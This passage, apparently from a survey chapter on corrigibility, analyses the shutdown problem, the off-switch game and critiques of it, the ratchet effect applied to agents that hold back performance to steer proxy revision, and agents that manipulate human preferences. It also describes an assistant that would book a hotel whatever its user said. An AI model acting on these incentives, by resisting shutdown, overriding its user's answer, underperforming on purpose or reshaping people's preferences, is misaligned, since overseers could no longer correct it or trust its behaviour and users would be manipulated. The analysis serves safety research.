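Designing an agent with no incentive to prevent or cause a revision is difficult. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems showing that agents that satisfy some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so.

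### The off-switch game

Perhaps the agent could have a reason to welcome correction. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study an agent that tries to maximise the human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. The agent is considering an action that would give the human a utility of U_a. It has three options:

- It can act at once, which yields U_a.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
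- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which yields U_a, or switches the agent off, which yields 0.

A rational human allows the action exactly when U_a is at least zero. Waiting therefore yields U_a when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, so it is never worse than either of the other options. The advantage of waiting over the better of the two is

Δ = min{E[U_a | U_a > 0] · P(U_a > 0), E[−U_a | U_a < 0] · P(U_a < 0)}.

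The first term is what the agent gains by waiting instead of switching itself off, and the second is what it gains by waiting instead of acting. Both are positive if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses an example from Russell in which a digital assistant can book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice, or ask her first. The assistant's estimate of the booking's value to her is uniform between −40 and 60, so booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If the assistant asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice agrees, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, the estimated probability that Alice wants the hotel is 90%, and asking is only slightly better than booking without asking (40.5 against 40).

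This works only because Alice's answer depends on what she wants. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would yield a mixture of U_a and 0, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work by Soares and others, who tried to make an agent accept shutdown by adjusting its utility function, but at best made it indifferent.

The result does not apply directly to an agent that pursues a proxy, because such an agent has no uncertainty about its objective. For the result to apply, the agent would have to treat the proxy as evidence about what the human wants. In the running example, suppose an agent at (4, 2) thinks there is a 90% chance that the human cares only about happiness and a 10% chance that true utility is x + y. Continuing to (4.25, 0) would gain 0.25 in the first case and lose 1.75 in the second. The expected gain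 is about 0.05 if the agent continues without asking and about 0.22 if it lets a rational human decide. An agent that took the proxy as its goal would be certain of gaining 0.25 by continuing, so it would have no reason to ask.

### Uncertain agents and fallible humans

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the risk of human error with a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch. An agent that is certain of U_a has no reason to wait for anyone who might choose wrongly. In that case, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational, and even then it is no better than the best alternative.

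For an uncertain agent, the answer depends on how its uncertainty compares with the human's unreliability. Suppose the agent's belief about U_a is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let q(U_a) be the probability that the human allows the action, and let C be the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The advantage of waiting is then

Δ = σ² E[q′(U_a)] − |μ| P(C).

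The slope q′ measures how strongly the human's choice responds to the value of the action. The last term is what the agent would expect to lose if the human overruled it for reasons unrelated to that value. If the human is rational and μ = 1, Δ is 0.08 when σ = 1 and 0.40 when σ = 2. If the human decides by tossing a coin, q′ is zero and Δ is −0.5 for both values of σ.

Designers cannot solve the problem just by making the agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty strengthens the agent's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, because it can no longer tell which action to propose. The loss of usefulness is larger when the agent has more actions to choose from.

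Later work generalises the off-switch game. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the agent's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever its beliefs or the form of the human's irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the human has bounded rationality, uncertainty is necessary for the agent to leave its off switch working. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber and colleagues (2025) let the human and the agent have different information. Limited communication between them never reduces their common payoff under optimal play, but it can make the agent defer less.

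The original game and the signalling version have only one decision, but proxy revision is repeated, so an agent that expects many revisions must consider how its behaviour now will affect later ones. The original game also makes the human's choice the agent's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent with other sources might prefer to disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

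### When the agent does not defer

Neth gives two reasons why the result may fail even for an agent that is uncertain about human preferences. The first is that the agent may not value information. The argument for waiting resembles I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by conditionalisation, the standard rule for revising probabilities after learning something.

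Neither assumption is safe. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and others allow beliefs too vague for exact probabilities. Under either kind of theory, an agent may sometimes prefer not to learn, for instance because the evidence might mislead it. Designers might choose such theories because many people are averse to risk and ambiguity. Exact conditionalisation is also computationally intractable in general, so a real agent could at best approximate it. Neth points out that any positive probability of updating wrongly is enough to make an agent refuse free information in some situation.

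The second reason is that the human's answer may be misleading. People lie about their preferences, deceive themselves or speak over a noisy line. Suppose the assistant is again 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, but that her answer is wrong with probability ε. Asking and obeying then has an expected value of

0.9 (1 − ε) · 45 − 0.1 ε · 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

This falls below 40, the value of booking without asking, once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

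An assistant in this position still satisfies Good's theorem, because it can learn from Alice's answer without obeying it. If ε is 2% and Alice says no, the assistant concludes that there is still a 16% chance she wants the hotel. She would gain much more from a good booking than she would lose from a bad one, so booking still has an expected value of about 2.8. The assistant would therefore be willing to listen to Alice but would book the hotel whatever she said.

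The 1.2% threshold depends heavily on the example. It is low because the assistant expects to lose very little if it books wrongly. In the running example, the agent at (4, 2) faces a possible loss of 1.75 against a possible gain of 0.25, and would let the human decide even if the human's answer were wrong up to 44% of the time.

Whether the assistant asks depends on which decisions the human gets wrong, as well as how often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U_a/β)). If β is 1, Alice answers wrongly about 1.4% of the time, which is above Neth's threshold. But nearly all these errors concern bookings that hardly matter to her, so asking is worth 40.48 and the assistant asks. Neth's objection is therefore strongest when people also make mistakes about important decisions.

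Neth anticipates the reply that an agent should not always obey someone who is probably mistaken, and he agrees that the agent's reasoning may be sound if its prior beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. If deference depends on the agent's prior beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. When a human tries to replace the current proxy, an agent that is too confident in that proxy would treat the attempt as a probable mistake.

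Neth also denies that rare failures are harmless, since a single one could cause irreversible damage. In an example from Russell, an agent stops climate change in a way that permanently turns the sky orange. Neth sees a general dilemma, in which strong assumptions about an agent allow a proof that it will defer but may not hold for real agents, while weaker assumptions cover more agents but do not allow the proof.

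### The ratchet effect

An agent can also influence a revision by performing worse than it could. Economists know this problem from central planning, where planners used a factory's current output to set its future targets. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models an enterprise that weighs the reward for higher output now against harder targets later. The resulting tendency to hold back is called the ratchet effect.

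In a hypothetical two-year example, a factory earns a bonus of 1 for every unit above its target, and each such unit raises next year's target by half a unit. An extra unit this year earns 1 now but reduces next year's bonus by 0.5. If the factory values both years equally, it stops producing extra units when one more would cost 0.5 in effort and materials, rather than 1 as it would with a fixed target.

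Here the planner follows a fixed rule, but in practice planners usually set new terms after seeing the results. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) therefore studies a planner who cannot commit to future terms and does not know whether a firm is productive. In each of two periods, the planner offers a fixed payment and a bonus per unit, and the firm chooses its output.

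In a single period, the best scheme of this kind leaves an unproductive firm with no profit. A productive firm makes a profit, which grows with the probability that the planner assigns to the firm being unproductive. A productive firm may therefore produce little in the first period to get easier terms in the second. To counter this, the planner may offer a larger first-period bonus than would be best in a single period. Laffont and Tirole (1988) allow a continuous range of productivity levels and put more emphasis on pooling, where different firms behave alike and the planner cannot tell them apart. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, shows that the employer cannot induce any effort level between the lowest and the highest.

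Experiments in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) produced substantial ratchet effects, which nearly disappeared once firms or workers had to compete. Evidence from real companies needs more care because, as *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) shows, tests in earlier studies can detect a ratchet effect where none exists.

### From targets to proxies

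The basic incentive carries over to proxy revision if the agent looks ahead and the human responds predictably to its results. In the two-period example, suppose the agent could raise happiness from 2 to 4 in the first interval but raises it only to 3.30. Happiness is then still slightly more sensitive than beauty, so a human who looks only at sensitivities keeps happiness as the proxy. In the second interval the agent raises happiness to 4.25 and lets beauty fall to 0. Happiness at the ends of the two intervals adds up to 7.55, compared with 6 if the agent had raised it to 4 at first and accepted the replacement of its proxy. True utility falls from 6.64 at the revision, almost the highest possible, to 4.25 at the end.

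A human who also respects the limit on safe steps would avoid this loss. At 3.30, happiness can safely rise by only 0.04, so the human would switch the agent off. But the limit works only if the human knows how fast the agent can move. A human who estimates this from the agent's past speed faces the same problem as a planner who estimates a firm's productivity from its output.

A planner who could promise not to raise targets would remove the factory's reason to hold back. A human who promised never to change the proxy would also remove the agent's reason to hold back, but would have to accept the losses that come with a fixed proxy. The human could instead commit to a rule for revising it, but a forward-looking agent can still adapt to a known rule, as the factory does.

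Other features of the economic models need not apply to artificial agents. Managers hold back partly to avoid effort, which an artificial agent need not mind. It would hold back to protect the attributes in its current proxy. Competition helps in the labour market because firms and workers have alternatives, but the models of proxy revision include nothing equivalent. Unlike planners, designers can choose what the agent optimises. If it optimises only for the current interval, it has nothing to gain from influencing the next revision.

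### When the agent can change what the human wants

In the models so far, true utility stays the same while the proxy changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a person's cognitive state θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, determines the reward function R_θ that they use to judge the agent. The agent's actions can change both the outside world and θ.

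In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob does not want this and gives the first such action a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates every further such action at 100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, three steps yield −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If the system plans more than two steps ahead, the best policy by this measure is to influence Bob.

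After the first step, Bob would approve an objective that rewards showing him conspiracy theories. His approval shows that the objective matches his present preferences, but the system produced those preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out that even if designers periodically relearn the reward, someone whose preferences the system has locked in may ask for more of the same.

Similarly, suppose that the agent in the running example can make the human stop caring about beauty, so that true utility changes from x + y to x. If the agent then moves from (2, 4) to (4.25, 0), the human rates the result at 4.25, the highest possible value for someone who cares only about x. By their original preferences, utility has fallen from 6 to 4.25. Whether the revision was good depends on which preferences one uses to judge it.

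Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. They argue that it may not be possible to tell from the mathematics alone which reward function should count. The influence on Bob could look like a benefit if the same numbers came with a different story.

A rating far below −100 for the first step might be more accurate if Bob really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, but the later Bob could then raise his own ratings in response, and the two could continue like this indefinitely. Adding up their ratings also assumes that the scores of a person's earlier and later selves are comparable, which philosophers dispute.

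### Would a shorter planning horizon help?

An agent that plans only a short way ahead has less time to benefit from changing someone's preferences. Carroll and colleagues analyse a simple case with two reward functions, no randomness and a permanent change of preferences. Suppose the agent maximises the sum of the person's ratings as they are given, and can obtain a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it. They prove that all optimal policies then change the person's preferences whenever the horizon is long enough.

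A short planning horizon does not always prevent an agent from influencing the human, because some influence raises its score immediately. Clickbait brings an immediate click but gradually destroys users' trust, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon might make it worthwhile to encourage addictive habits. The suggestion that an agent should optimise only for the current interval has the same problem as other short horizons. Such an agent would have no incentive to influence the next revision, but it might still change the human's preferences if that raised its score immediately.

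### Which preferences should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria, each of which says whose judgement the agent should try to satisfy.

| Criterion | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | Often rewards changing the person |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | Can lock them in, and can still reward influence |
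| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the agent | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences further |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, provided that the agent does not alter how they develop | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, one step ahead | Still allows influence with an immediate benefit |
| Privileged reward | One set that someone declares correct | Someone has to choose it |
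| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | May allow only inaction |

Accepting a revision because the human approves of it afterwards amounts to using final reward, the criterion that gives the agent the most freedom to influence people. Judging everything by the human's initial preferences can also go wrong, though it seems safer. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would be unhappy as one. An agent that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it even after he has come to hate it.

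ParetoUD is their own proposal. It requires the agent's policy to score at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass this test, it selects those for which no other passing policy scores higher under one reward function without scoring lower under another. In Bob's case, only inaction passes.

The criterion is more useful when the preferences conflict less. In the running example, suppose that inaction leaves the state at (2, 4), that the human's utility is either x + y or x, and that only the final state matters. Moving to the balanced state, (3.32, 3.32), increases both utilities. Moving on to (4, 2) returns x + y to its initial value of 6, and moving further would fail the test. ParetoUD therefore allows any state on the resource limit with happiness between 3.32 and 4, but does not choose among them.

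To use this criterion when revising the objective, the human would have to know which preferences the agent could produce in them, including ones they have never had. Carroll and colleagues assume that the reward functions representing these preferences, and the ways they change, are known. The criterion also requires a definition of inaction, which raises the same difficulties as the baselines for impact measures. They conclude that even with all this information, designers must either accept an agent that may do very little or judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.
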